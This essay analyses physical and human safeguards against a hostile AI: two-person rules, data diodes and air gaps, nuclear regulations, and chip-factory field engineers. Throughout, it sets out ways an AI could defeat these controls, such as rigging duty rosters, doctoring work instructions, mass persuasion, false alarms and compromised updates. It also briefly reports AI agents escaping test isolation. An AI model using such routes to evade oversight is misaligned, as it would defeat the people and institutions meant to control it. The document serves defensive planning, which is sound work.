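According to ClearanceJobs (2025), the Defense Department's Personnel Reliability Program covers people who work with nuclear weapons, the systems for commanding them, or special nuclear material such as plutonium. A certifying official decides whether each person is reliable enough to start, and the evaluation continues for as long as they hold the post. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024) requires certified service members to take a drug test every calendar year. The program also relies on people to report problems, including their own. Someone who loses certification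 has a right to due process and can apply for reinstatement.

The Department of Energy, whose laboratories and plants build and maintain the warheads, has a similar Human Reliability Program. The Code of Federal Regulations and the Department of Energy's *What Is the HRP?* give this schedule:

| Check | How often |
|---|---|
| Supervisor's review | Every year |
| Medical assessment and psychological evaluation | Every year |
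| Written psychological test | Every third year |
| Management evaluation | Every year |
| Personnel security review | Every year |
| Drug and alcohol tests | At the start, then at random at least once every 12 months |

This is stricter than the medical examination reactor operators have every two years. Some posts also require a counterintelligence evaluation. Using a hallucinogen in the past five years disqualifies a person. Other illegal drug use, a security concern, or an illness or medicine that may affect judgment can also disqualify them. Doctors and psychologists judge fitness against a written job description, which the employer must supply before they begin, according to FindLaw.

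Figures on removals are scarce. *Personnel Security Assurance Program* (2001), a report on one of the Energy Department's earlier programs, examined everyone removed from it between 1992 and 2000. In a typical year, less than 5 percent of removals resulted from doubts about a person's loyalty, trustworthiness or reliability. Most people were removed because they retired, their paperwork was late or their job changed. The percentage is a share of removals, not of the workforce, so it doesn't measure how many unreliable people there were or how many the program missed.

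### The arithmetic of collusion

Suppose, for illustration, that an outsider could turn one worker in a thousand. If a supervisor picks two workers independently, the chance that the outsider could turn both is:

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, or one in a million.

As with a reactor's backup systems, that holds only if the failures are independent. Now suppose that one pair in 500 faces a deception good enough to fool half of the people who encounter it, and that nobody else can be turned. The chance for any one worker is still 1/500 × 1/2, or one in a thousand. But the chance for a pair is:

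1/500 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2,000.

Losing both people is now 500 times more likely, even though each worker is as reliable as before, so screening them individually wouldn't reveal the difference. Adding a third person would also help far less. If the workers' weaknesses were independent, a third person would cut the risk from one in a million to one in a billion, but against the shared deception the risk only falls from one in 2,000 to one in 4,000.

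Supervisors can rotate partners so that pairs don't become too friendly to report each other, but rotation can also bring together two people whom an outsider could recruit. A workforce of 10,000 would include about ten such people. If everyone got a random partner each shift, two of the ten would be paired about once every 220 shifts. They might never find out about each other, but an outsider who had recruited both could tell them when they were working together. An AI that controlled the duty roster could pair them deliberately, so supervisors should also keep the roster out of its control.

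The two-person rule works well for authorizing an action but badly for overriding a machine. If two people had to agree before cutting power to a runaway data center, an AI could prevent the shutdown by getting either of them to refuse, and the chance that at least one could be made to refuse is about one in 500. It would be better to let either person stop the machines and require both to restart them, although one deceived worker could then cause an outage.

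### Minot: four checks that nobody made properly

On August 30, 2007, a B-52 bomber flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana with six nuclear-armed cruise missiles under one wing. The bomber's crew believed the missiles were unarmed. The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) traces the mistake to a change of plan. The Air Force was removing warheads from missiles and then flying the missiles to Barksdale 12 at a time, on two racks called pylons. Staff at Minot replaced one of the scheduled pylons with another whose parts were closer to expiring. They updated the movement plan but not the crews' daily work documents, so the crews collected the original pylon, whose missiles still had their warheads.

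Four groups should have checked what was in the missiles. The crew that opened the storage building didn't do so properly, and the towing crew and the aircraft's crew chief also failed to verify the load. DVIDS's *Air Force Relieves Commanders Involved in Nuclear Weapons Incident* reports that the bomber's navigator inspected only the pylon under the right wing, which was the unarmed one. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call* reports that the missiles then sat on the ramp at Barksdale for nine hours before anyone noticed the warheads. A ground crew there finally followed the procedure and found them.

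The four checks weren't independent, because everyone thought the missiles were unarmed and each group received them from people who thought so too.

The procedure had also become laxer over the years. Crews were supposed to spend about 45 minutes checking the storage building before starting any other work, but they had begun hooking up the trailer during the check to save effort. Placards and orange cones had once marked the unarmed missiles, but Minot had come to use only a sheet of paper somewhere on the pylon. Crews no longer signed for bomber weapons by serial number at each handover, although missile-silo crews still did. The Defense Science Board interviewed other crews and found that some didn't think "verify" meant going to look.

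Inspectors missed all of this. Larry Welch, the retired general who led the investigation, told senators that inspections had become too narrow to show whether units were ready, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. His task force recommended bringing back signed handovers, storing armed and unarmed missiles separately and making inspections more thorough. A follow-up review about three and a half years after the flight found progress but also serious remaining problems, and recommended fewer inspections of bomber and missile units, according to Kristensen in *Defense Science Board*.

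An out-of-date work document and a habit of trusting the previous crew were enough to cause the error at Minot, without anyone being bribed or threatened. A hostile AI that could edit work documents could deliberately supply an out-of-date one. The Barksdale crew had no special reason for suspicion either, but they examined the missiles instead of relying on the paperwork.

### Malmstrom: when everyone has the same reason to keep quiet

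Seven years later, the Air Force discovered that nuclear missile launch officers at Malmstrom, in Montana, had been cheating on their monthly proficiency exams. The reliability program covered these officers. Investigators found the cheating by accident when they saw exam material on officers' phones during a drug investigation, Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson explained in the U.S. Air Force's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014). Four officers were at the center of the ring, and the cheating may have begun as early as November 2011, two years before it ended.

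The main investigation confirmed misconduct by 79 officers. Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired* reports that most had sent or received answers, three had asked for answers without getting any, and five had known about the cheating and said nothing. Malmstrom had roughly 190 launch officers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cheating at Malmstrom* (2014), so about 42 percent of them were involved. The chance that two randomly paired officers were both among the 79 would have been about one in six.

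A two-person rule relies on each partner being willing to report the other. None of the first 34 officers the Air Force identified had reported the exam cheating, according to Air Force Global Strike Command, which decertified all of them. Cheating on an exam is very different from misusing a weapon, however, and Wilson said the safety of the nuclear force was never at risk.

Commanders sometimes used the test scores alone to decide whom to promote, so officers felt they had to get 100 percent every month. The pass mark was 90 percent, and Wilson said none of the officers who cheated needed the answers to reach it. The investigation also found that leaders had pressed for high scores while "tacitly condoning" help for colleagues who might fall short, according to the Washington Examiner's *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership*. The Observer-Reporter reports that some instructors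 had led trainees to expect such help before they reached their first base.

Both members of a launch crew therefore had the same motives to cheat and to stay quiet. Yearly drug tests and medical reviews couldn't have detected this, because the individuals weren't unusual. The Air Force removed nine commanders and other leaders, accepted the resignation of the base's missile wing commander, and promised to put less weight on classroom scores. Wilson also said fear of failure had kept airmen from admitting weaknesses. This matters for defending against AI deception, because a worker who suspects an AI has fooled him needs to be able to say so without ending his career.

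When a reporter asked how the Air Force knew the cheating hadn't spread, Wilson said he had asked every crew member to disclose anything that might disqualify them. He added that the evidence hadn't led outside Malmstrom. Asking people to report themselves is reasonable, but it is least effective with people who have the most to hide.

### Human decisions on nuclear use

These rules govern the people who handle weapons or carry out a launch order. Governments have also said that people should make the decision to use nuclear weapons. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) noted that Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on this in November 2024 at a meeting in Lima, Peru. Their agreement was a political statement rather than a treaty, and it included no way to check compliance. Biden left office two months later, so its force now depends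 on whether the two governments choose to honor it.

The United States put a similar policy into law in its defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025. Under Section 1638, the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision on nuclear weapons, according to the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*. According to AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, the section's official heading begins "Sense of Congress", a phrase that lawmakers normally use for an opinion rather than a command, so the section is closer to a declaration than an enforceable ban.

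The policy appears to still stand. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) reviews the main AI provisions of the following year's act and some in the drafts for fiscal 2027, and none of the provisions it discusses changes the policy. The Pentagon requires less human involvement for other weapons. Its directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which can mean that a commander decides to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself. Officials can also waive the directive's review process when the military need is urgent.

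Requiring a human action guards against software that launches a missile on its own, but much less against software that misinforms the person who decides. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop section 1638, explains in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the policy lets the military use AI in early warning and strategic communications. A president who acted on a false warning would still be taking a positive human action.

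### If the outsider can talk to everyone at once

A human recruiter can work on only one or a few people at a time, while an AI could hold thousands of conversations at once. There is now good evidence that the AI would also be more persuasive in each one. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, in which they tried to persuade 6,923 people over 18,978 conversations. The team included researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford University.

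In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The AI systems moved opinion by about 13 points compared with a control group that chatted about something neutral. Ordinary people moved it by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. After the debaters had spent hours studying the AI that beat them, they still moved opinion by only 9.7 points.

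In the fourth experiment, which involved real money, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 percent of the bonus, and the AI by 21.3 percent.

None of this shows that an AI could talk a weapons technician into tampering with a warhead. The participants were paid volunteers with little at stake, no training, no oath and no partner watching them. The effect on screened professionals might be tiny. But a small effect on individuals matters more when a safeguard relies on pairs. If persuasion raised the share of workers who could be turned from one in 1,000 to one in 100, the chance that both members of an independently chosen pair could be turned would rise a hundredfold, from one in a million to one in 10,000. An AI that approached 500 such pairs would have about a 5 percent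 chance of turning both members of at least one pair.

It would also be harder to keep the two partners' judgments independent. The same AI could tell both the same false story, tailored to convince each of them, and each might take the other's agreement as confirmation. Hackenburg and colleagues found that participants were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and that both kinds were about equally persuasive. Someone who sincerely believes a false story would pass a drug test and probably a psychological evaluation too.

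The study does suggest one defense, because the AI's advantage seems to have come mostly from the amount of information it could deliver. When the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it did no better than the coached ones. A plant could therefore limit on-duty operators to brief messages from known senders, and have the two partners check an unusual instruction through separate sources, at least one of them a person they know. This wouldn't control what operators read at home, where the AI could write to them without limit.

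Delay might also help. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. But power plant operators can't wait months before acting on an instruction, and the study doesn't show how much of the effect would fade overnight. An AI that kept talking to the same people might keep the effect from fading.

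## Air gaps and one-way links

A two-person rule does little against an AI that can operate the equipment over a network, because the AI doesn't need either person's help. Engineers can remove the network connection, or let data through it in only one direction, so that an outsider has to go through people on site to change anything.

### Air gaps, data diodes and unconnected controls

An air gap cuts a whole network off from the outside, so people have to carry data in on a USB drive, a laptop or a new piece of equipment, according to Waterfall Security's *Cross-Domain Solutions* (2025). Waterfall, which sells one-way links, warns that some people now also use "air gap" for networks with an indirect connection to the internet. A regulator who is told that a plant has an air gap should therefore ask whether its network has any indirect connection.

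Computers inside an air gap can still send commands to one another, and hostile software that someone carries in may reach all of them. A control with no network connection avoids this weakness because no computer can send it a message. The simplest example is a switch wired directly to a pump's motor. When someone turns the switch, the pump stops even if hackers control every computer on the site, as long as no computer can override the switch farther along the wire. The hardwired buttons that back up a reactor's computers work the same way.

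A data diode is a connection, so a network that uses one doesn't have an air gap in the strict sense. In an optical diode, a transmitter on the plant's side sends pulses of light through a fiber to a receiver on the other side. The plant's side has no receiver and the other side has no transmitter, so nothing can travel back along the fiber. Defendable Technologies' *Security Target* claims that no data can pass backward through the manufacturer's diode, "either explicitly or covertly". A firewall also restricts traffic, but it relies on software settings that an attacker or a careless employee might change. To reverse a diode, someone would have to go to the site and replace hardware.

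Even a perfect diode can't verify that the plant's readings are true. It also doesn't protect against an infected USB drive or an unrecorded second cable. Because it can't carry a reply confirming that data arrived, the plant's operators may not know when some is missing.

If hostile software gets in by another route, a diode still limits what the intruder can do with it. The software may report what it finds through the outward link, but the intruder can't send new instructions back. A security manual from GCSB, New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, notes that one-way links make it much harder to use the same path both to attack a network and to take information out. Without new instructions, ordinary hostile software would have to follow a plan written beforehand, but software that included a capable AI might make its own decisions once inside, which would reduce the diode's advantage.

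Organizations that hold secrets can install a diode the other way round, so that documents can come in but can't leave. If an AI's data center were set up this way, people could send the AI questions but would never get an answer. Isolating the equipment that an AI might attack is usually more practical than isolating the AI.

### An AI that can watch a generator but not control it

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from US agencies and their counterparts in six other countries, includes a made-up case in which a power plant's operators want an AI to warn them before the generator breaks down. The AI is supposed to predict failures 30 days ahead and reduce downtime by 25 percent.

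Sensors in a power plant measure a generator's temperature and vibration. A computer in the plant sends a copy of the readings to an AI in a distant data center through a data diode, which only lets data flow out of the plant. The AI predicts that a bearing will fail within a month. It can't slow the generator, so it sends a warning to a maintenance planner in the company's office, who telephones the control room. An operator checks the bearing with a handheld vibration meter, whose readings don't pass through the AI. If the operator then decides to reduce power, they use switches on a panel with no network connection.

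Even if the AI turned out to be hostile, it couldn't shut down the generator or change its settings. It could keep quiet about a real fault, but this would do limited harm if the plant had kept its routine inspections, ordinary alarms and automatic shutdown. Its best remaining option would be to persuade someone to do the wrong thing.

False warnings might not look suspicious, because even an honest system can produce a lot of them. Suppose 2 out of 100 generators are about to fail, and the AI flags 90 percent of the failing ones and 5 percent of the healthy ones. On average it would flag 1.8 failing generators and 4.9 healthy ones, so about 73 percent of its warnings would be wrong. Operators used to these odds would at least learn to check before acting. An AI that was nearly always right would be more dangerous, because after a few years operators might stop checking its warnings with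 the vibration meter.

The same AI might also monitor 40 power plants and tell them all to shut down for urgent repairs on the same day. Each plant's staff would see only one plausible warning. Someone at the grid operator would have to notice the pattern and ask the plants to keep running until people had inspected the bearings.

This arrangement suits decisions that can wait for a telephone call, but it wouldn't work for balancing the grid within milliseconds.

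### What US nuclear plants have to do

The main US cybersecurity rule for existing reactors is section 73.54 of Title 10, reproduced in eCFR's *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*. Since 2009 it has required plant owners to provide "high assurance" that they have adequately protected certain computers and networks from cyberattack. These include the systems used for safety, security and emergency response, and any support equipment whose failure would harm them. Each owner needs an NRC-approved cybersecurity plan, but the rule doesn't mention air gaps or diodes.

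*Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2022), a draft of the current revision of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Regulatory Guide 5.71, describes an acceptable design with five nested security levels. Safety and security equipment belongs in Level 4, the innermost. Data can flow out from Level 4 to Level 3 and from Level 3 to Level 2, but not back. The draft describes hardware as preferable to software for enforcing this one-way flow. The commission issued the final revision in February 2023.

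A plant can also digitally isolate a device from all others, even those on its own level. The device could still exchange analog signals, such as a voltage that rises with temperature. This is close to an unconnected control, although the device may contain software.

According to the draft, a diode alone doesn't satisfy the rule, because an attacker might get around it through portable drives, wireless signals, suppliers or people on site. The draft advises staff to trace every cable from a protected device outward, and to examine the power, ventilation and fire suppression that the device depends on. The second check is easy to overlook, but a hostile AI that controlled a room's cooling could disable an isolated computer there without connecting to it.

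The draft still lets equipment at a less secure level start communicating with more secure equipment as an exception, if the owner provides a full justification and a risk analysis. Each exception slightly weakens the one-way rule, and someone has to keep checking whether the plant still needs the exception.

Regulatory guides aren't binding, so an owner can propose a different method. But the owner must carry out the plan that the NRC approves, and can't simply remove a diode that the plan includes. The duty to isolate a reactor's computers therefore comes from each plant's own plan, and there is no general ban on connecting them.

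In 2014 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, petitioned to narrow the rule to fewer systems, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) (2021) refused seven years later. A larger change may come from the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a June proposal that would revise the agency's security rules to make them more efficient. As of May, the NRC planned to publish the final version on January 11, 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026). It still appears to be a proposal as of December 2026. Plants licensed under the new Part 53 have a separate cybersecurity rule, section 73.110.

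### The 2025 guidance on AI in industrial plants

The guidance that CISA and its partners published on December 3, 2025, applies to *operational technology*, meaning the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. It covers far more sites than the nuclear rules, but it is voluntary.

CISA and its partners recommend that plants push data out to an AI system and give the system no standing access to the plant's network. They recommend one-way transfers when data has to go to a business network. This advice is close to the generator example, though a plant could follow much of it with software instead of a data diode.

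They also want people involved in important decisions, and they say plants should limit how far AI can control equipment without a person in the loop, because a problem may grow before operators notice it. They say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". If an AI can change control settings, they recommend adding points at which a person has to intervene, such as when a reading passes a safety threshold.

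The guidance recommends that every process using AI be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. It advises plants to decide in advance how poorly the AI must perform before they switch, and to include ways to bypass or replace it in their emergency procedures. The agencies share Bainbridge's worry that operators will lose their manual skills. They suggest training staff to check the AI against their own senses and separate instruments, as the operator in the example does with the vibration meter.

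The agencies had unreliable or hacked AI in mind, but most of their advice would also help against an AI that was hostile from the start. Their suggestion to display information about the AI's performance, ideally on the screens operators already use to run the plant, may be an exception. If the AI is outside a diode, this requires a path back into the control room, which the diode was meant to eliminate. A separate screen that shares no network with the controls would be less convenient but safer.

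### How isolation fails

A network connection can defeat a safeguard that staff think is working. On January 25, 2003, the Slammer computer worm spread across the internet and reached the network of Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. According to OODA Loop (2003), staff had believed that a firewall protected them.

The firewall would have blocked the worm, but a consultant's company had a direct line into the corporate network behind the firewall, and that network was linked to the plant's. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Information Notice 2003-14* (2003), the worm produced so much traffic that the plant's computers couldn't communicate, and operators lost a display of important safety readings for 4 hours and 50 minutes and a second monitoring computer for 6 hours and 9 minutes.

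The worm didn't affect the plant's control or protection systems. The reactor had been shut down for almost a year and contained no fuel, and the safety display had an analog backup that kept working. The NRC told reporters that its regulations required safety-related systems to be isolated or to only send data (OODA Loop, 2003). The two monitoring computers didn't count as safety equipment, although CBS News reported that operators use them to follow pressure and temperature during accidents. The rule had protected the machinery but not all of the operators' information, and inadequate information was the operators' problem at Three Mile Island.

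The failure was mostly due to poor communication between people. The NRC had warned plants about connections of this kind in February 2002. The company's information technology staff dealt with the warning but didn't tell the engineers who ran the plant's computers. The engineers also didn't know that Microsoft had released a fix for the weakness six months before the worm appeared. Afterward, the company put a firewall between the corporate and plant networks and required staff to document every external connection.

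Representative Edward Markey questioned the NRC about the incident in an October 2003 letter, which the NRC has published. The agency had told him that the company hadn't violated NRC requirements. It had also run pilot studies of cybersecurity at four of the country's 104 nuclear plants and found "common vulnerabilities relating to the network architecture". The NRC has since introduced section 73.54, so these findings are weak evidence about nuclear plants today, but they suggest that Davis-Besse was not an isolated case at the time.

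Unlike Slammer, which nobody had aimed at a nuclear plant, Stuxnet was a deliberate attack on Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Researchers discovered it in 2010. SecurityWeek reports that the plant's control system had no internet connection and that Stuxnet is thought to have arrived on USB sticks people brought in. It damaged some of the centrifuges that enriched the uranium while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Because of the air gap, the attackers needed someone to carry the software inside, but that person didn't have to know what was on the stick.

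In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents in supposedly isolated tests had broken into the systems of outside organizations.

New equipment can also introduce connections that a plant's operators didn't ask for. CISA and its partners warn that some industrial devices now have built-in AI that may need the internet to work. They advise buyers to ask whether a device can run without constant access to the vendor's cloud, and to insist on being able to switch the AI features off. Operators who traced a plant's cables five years ago might need to do it again after replacing a few controllers.

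### What isolation costs

Software behind a diode still needs updates, and they can't arrive through the diode. SecurityWeek reports that diode manufacturers suggested carrying updates in by hand or using a dial-up line. A dial-up line bypasses the diode, which defeats its purpose. If a technician carries updates in on a USB drive, the technician becomes the new route into the plant.

Suppose a plant has 300 isolated devices that each need four updates a year. If two people spend an hour delivering and checking each update, the work takes 2,400 hours a year, a little more than one full-time job. The wages are trivial for a power plant. The bigger problem is that any of the 1,200 deliveries could carry hostile software. If one in 10,000 carried some that the checks missed, the plant would have about an 11 percent chance of letting some in each year.

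The plant could combine the updates into four deliveries a year, which would reduce the chance to 0.04 percent, but a single bad delivery could then reach all 300 devices. Staff could limit the damage by updating a reactor's four protection divisions one at a time and watching each for several weeks before starting on the next. This would catch many ordinary faults, but hostile software could stay inactive until it was in all four divisions.

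The NRC's draft guide advises plants to check that an update contains no known malware and that nobody has altered it in transit. Neither check would detect new malware that the supplier had included without realizing it. If the supplier used a misaligned AI to write the update, a technician would carry the AI's code into the plant with everyone's approval. Having a second person accompany the delivery would help against a bribed technician but wouldn't prevent this.

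Another option is a cross-domain solution, a system that controls what data may pass between separate networks. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2019) describes it as a way to connect networks that would otherwise be isolated, even across an air gap. It saves staff trips to move data, but the plant's security then depends on whatever controls which data gets through.

Isolation also slows updates, so the equipment may keep known weaknesses for longer, which matters more once something gets through. But connected equipment isn't always updated promptly either. The server at Davis-Besse was on a network and had still gone six months without the fix.

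Losing remote maintenance could be the most expensive part of isolating a plant's network. A specialist who might have fixed a fault remotely in an hour has to travel to the plant. A 500-megawatt power plant that stood idle for two days waiting for the specialist would lose 24,000 megawatt-hours of output, worth $1.2 million at $50 per megawatt-hour. But the trip also helps keep AI dependent on people, because no AI can make the repair without a person who is willing to go.

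These drawbacks are smallest for equipment that is simple and rarely changes. For example, a data center could put manual switches that work without any network on its main breakers and backup generators. The switches would need occasional tests to show that they still cut the power, but no AI forecasts or monthly updates. The company could keep selling access to its servers over the internet, and someone in the electrical room could still turn them off.

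## Equipment makers' field engineers in chip factories

Chip factories depend on engineers from other companies to maintain their machines. Many of these engineers work for ASML, a Dutch company whose lithography machines print circuit patterns on silicon. Although they were not put there as a safeguard against AI, factories would struggle to keep making the most advanced chips, including those that run AI, without them. The United States has already used this kind of dependence against China's chip industry.

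### How an EUV machine works

A factory builds chips in layers on a silicon disc called a wafer. For each layer, it coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, and a lithography machine projects a pattern onto the film. Other machines then etch the pattern into the material beneath. Finishing a wafer takes hundreds of steps and up to six months, according to the *Strategic report* in ASML's annual report for 2025.

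The smallest feature that a lithography machine can print is roughly:

k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how well the machine's optics gather and focus light, and k depends on the rest of the process. If k is 0.3, a good deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machine with a wavelength of 193 nanometers and an aperture of 1.35 can print features about 43 nanometers wide. An extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machine with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers and an aperture of 0.33 can print features about 12 nanometers wide. Factories can print finer patterns with DUV by splitting a layer over several exposures, but each extra exposure adds cost and another chance of misalignment.

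No lamp or laser can produce EUV light directly. ASML's *Our business strategy* explains that an EUV machine fires laser pulses at tiny droplets of tin in a near vacuum. Each droplet turns into plasma 40 times hotter than the surface of the sun and gives off a burst of EUV light. The newest commercial machines do this 60,000 times a second. Because almost every material absorbs the light, the machine has to steer it using mirrors with more than 100 layers each, which ASML developed with the optics company Zeiss.

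ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines, largely because the technology took so long to develop. ASML began working on it about 25 years ago. Its first prototype, released in 2010, produced one watt of EUV light, and factories couldn't start volume production until the light source reached 250 watts in 2018. A competitor would also have to find suppliers as good as ASML's, which provide about 80 percent of what goes into its machines.

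This monopoly covers only one kind of machine a factory needs. Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron make equipment that deposits, etches or inspects a chip's layers, and they have field engineers too. A wafer has to go through all of these steps, so losing support for one kind of machine could eventually stop production even if the others still worked.

### What the engineers do

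ASML's support staff install machines, test that they meet specifications, and maintain and repair them. They also pass know-how to the customer, according to ASML's job notice *Field Service Engineer* (2026).

*Our business strategy* describes the work of an ASML engineer in Chandler, Arizona, who starts at 7 a.m. by reading about the problems his colleagues handled overnight. When a machine is down, first-line engineers work on it inside the factory while he studies its data remotely and coordinates the repair. If they can't fix it, specialists in particular parts of the machine step in. He specializes in the equipment that positions the wafer and the patterned mask. He needs the customer's permission for extra time on the machine and must justify the request with data. Local staff solve about 95 percent of problems, and ASML's regional network helps with the rest.

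Routine calibration needs less human work because measuring machines check the printed patterns and software calculates corrections for each exposure. The engineers are needed most when those corrections are no longer enough or a part fails.

ASML has around 10,000 support employees, according to its *Customer support*, and a total workforce of more than 44,000, according to its annual report. Services and upgrades brought in €8.2 billion in 2025, 26 percent more than the year before and a quarter of ASML's €32.7 billion in sales. *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen* attributes the growth mainly to customers having more machines in use and using them more heavily. In the third quarter of 2026, services and upgrades brought in €3.3 billion of €11.7 billion in sales, or 28 percent, according to ASML's *Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

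Customers pay this much because a stopped machine can cost them thousands of euros a minute. At €3,000 a minute, a day's stoppage would cost €4.3 million. ASML also stores spare parts near its customers and delivers more than 99 percent of them within 24 hours. A factory that lost ASML's support would lose a supply of parts as well as the people who fit them.

### The withdrawal from China in 2022

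In October 2022, the United States barred Americans from supporting advanced chip production in China without a license. American equipment makers withdrew engineers from Chinese plants, including plants run by the memory-chip maker YMTC. ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China, but its other employees could continue.

ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that the rules still bar Applied Materials, Lam and KLA from servicing machines in advanced Chinese plants, but allow ASML and Tokyo Electron to do so, even for types of machine they can no longer sell there.

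It is hard to tell how much the withdrawal reduced production, because the same US rules also cut off new machines and parts. It clearly didn't end advanced production, since SMIC, China's biggest chipmaker, makes AI processors for Huawei on DUV machines. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* cites industry insiders who think only about 40 percent of the chips on each wafer work, compared with the usual 80 percent. But the article attributes this to using older machines for very fine patterns, and doesn't mention poor maintenance.

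Chinese companies adapted partly by buying machines in advance. By one estimate, they have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. They also turned to Chinese equipment makers, whose share of sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to the broker Bernstein. DUV machines bought in advance need just as much servicing, so the companies still depend on foreign engineers, though domestic machines might eventually end that dependence.

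This weakens the hope that field engineers could stop a dangerous AI project. The withdrawal was partial, and the Chinese plants have had four years to prepare for a complete one.

### The MATCH Act

The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China. It also requires export licenses for the company's more advanced immersion machines (van Gerven, 2026, *US bill targets ASML's immersion business in China with expanded export curbs*). Immersion machines, the most capable DUV type, keep a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer. But the Netherlands still allows ASML to service the machines already in China.

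Members of the US Congress introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026 to close this gap. Under the original version of the US House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), US officials would press allied governments to require licenses for servicing equipment at certain Chinese plants, and to deny those licenses. If the allies didn't adopt matching controls within 150 days, the US could extend its own rules to their companies' machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that this would have stopped ASML from providing maintenance, software updates or spare parts for its machines in China.

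The Dutch government rejected the bill in November and called its reach beyond US borders "unacceptable" (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). Lawmakers have since softened the servicing provisions. Eastland reported in early December, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that companies would need US permission to service restricted machines but would not face an outright ban. An amendment drafted in June in the US House of Representatives (2026) had already proposed a presumption of denial for exports to key plants but only a license requirement for servicing.

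Congressional leaders have agreed to attach the act to the annual defense bill, which has passed every year for half a century. As of December 2026, the act does not appear to have become law.

A revocable license to service equipment may be a better model for a safeguard against AI than an outright ban on servicing. A ban forces the factory to find a substitute immediately and leaves the government with nothing further to threaten. With a license, the factory stays dependent on servicing for as long as officials are satisfied with the factory's conduct.

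People disagree about what a complete ban would achieve. ChinaTalk reports that supporters expect a machine would never run again once it broke down. IO+ predicts that yields would start to fall within 12 to 18 months, but gives no source. Skeptics reply that Chinese engineers could learn to do the work, since ASML and Tokyo Electron already have offices across China.

A pseudonymous lithography specialist quoted by Hindustan Times thinks that if ASML had to stop work in China, its machines there would probably pass to Shanghai Aishengna, an aspiring Chinese competitor. That company could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and study their data. Engineers whom ASML has ordered not to do a repair still know how to do it, and another employer may offer them a job. An AI with enough money could make the same offer through a company it controlled.

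A rough calculation shows how much would depend on a few skilled people. Suppose that each machine has two serious faults a month. Local staff can fix 95 percent of them, ASML's figure for problems of all kinds, and with no outside help the remaining 5 percent stop the machine for good. The chance that a machine is still running after a year is:

0.95²⁴ = 0.29, or 29 percent.

If the staff learned to fix 99 percent of the faults, the chance would rise to 79 percent. A factory could also take parts from broken machines to keep others running. The supporters of a ban may therefore be right about the first year but not about the fifth.

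### Separating the knowledge from the hands

ASML already separates some of the expert work from the manual work. The engineer in Arizona helps to diagnose a fault by looking at data while somebody else works on the machine. ASML also trains its customers' engineers to troubleshoot and maintain its machines, at centers in the Netherlands and Taiwan. Because of this training, a refusal by ASML's staff would have less effect unless the factory's own engineers joined them.

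AI is taking over more of the diagnosis. ASML uses it to predict failures and find the causes of faults, and is developing AI agents for harder investigations. Chatbots help engineers search the company's knowledge base. ASML says its newer, more complex machines, such as EUV, "still rely heavily on human expertise". Engineers check the AI's conclusions against the laws of physics.

An AI system at ASML also updates more than 90,000 work instructions, which about 15,000 engineers use. This could weaken the human chokepoint by turning what engineers know into text that an AI can learn from. A hostile AI could also change the instructions so that engineers who follow them exactly damage a machine or install a compromised part. At Minot Air Force Base, an out-of-date work document helped cause six nuclear warheads to be loaded onto a bomber by mistake. ASML could reduce the risk of misleading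 instructions by keeping the most important ones in a copy that no AI can edit.

*Tacit knowledge* is the part of an engineer's skill that nobody has written down. Lee's guess that it might take decades to replace a vanished semiconductor workforce depends on how much of this knowledge there is. In Cotra and Lee, interviewer Clara Collier suggests that automating the factories of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, would be very profitable. Lee isn't sure. TSMC would save thousands of salaries, but he doubts that its factories would run much faster. He expects they have already automated most routine tasks, leaving people to fix machines that break. He also suspects that one of the main obstacles to making chips in America is that Taiwanese experts know things that are hard to write down.

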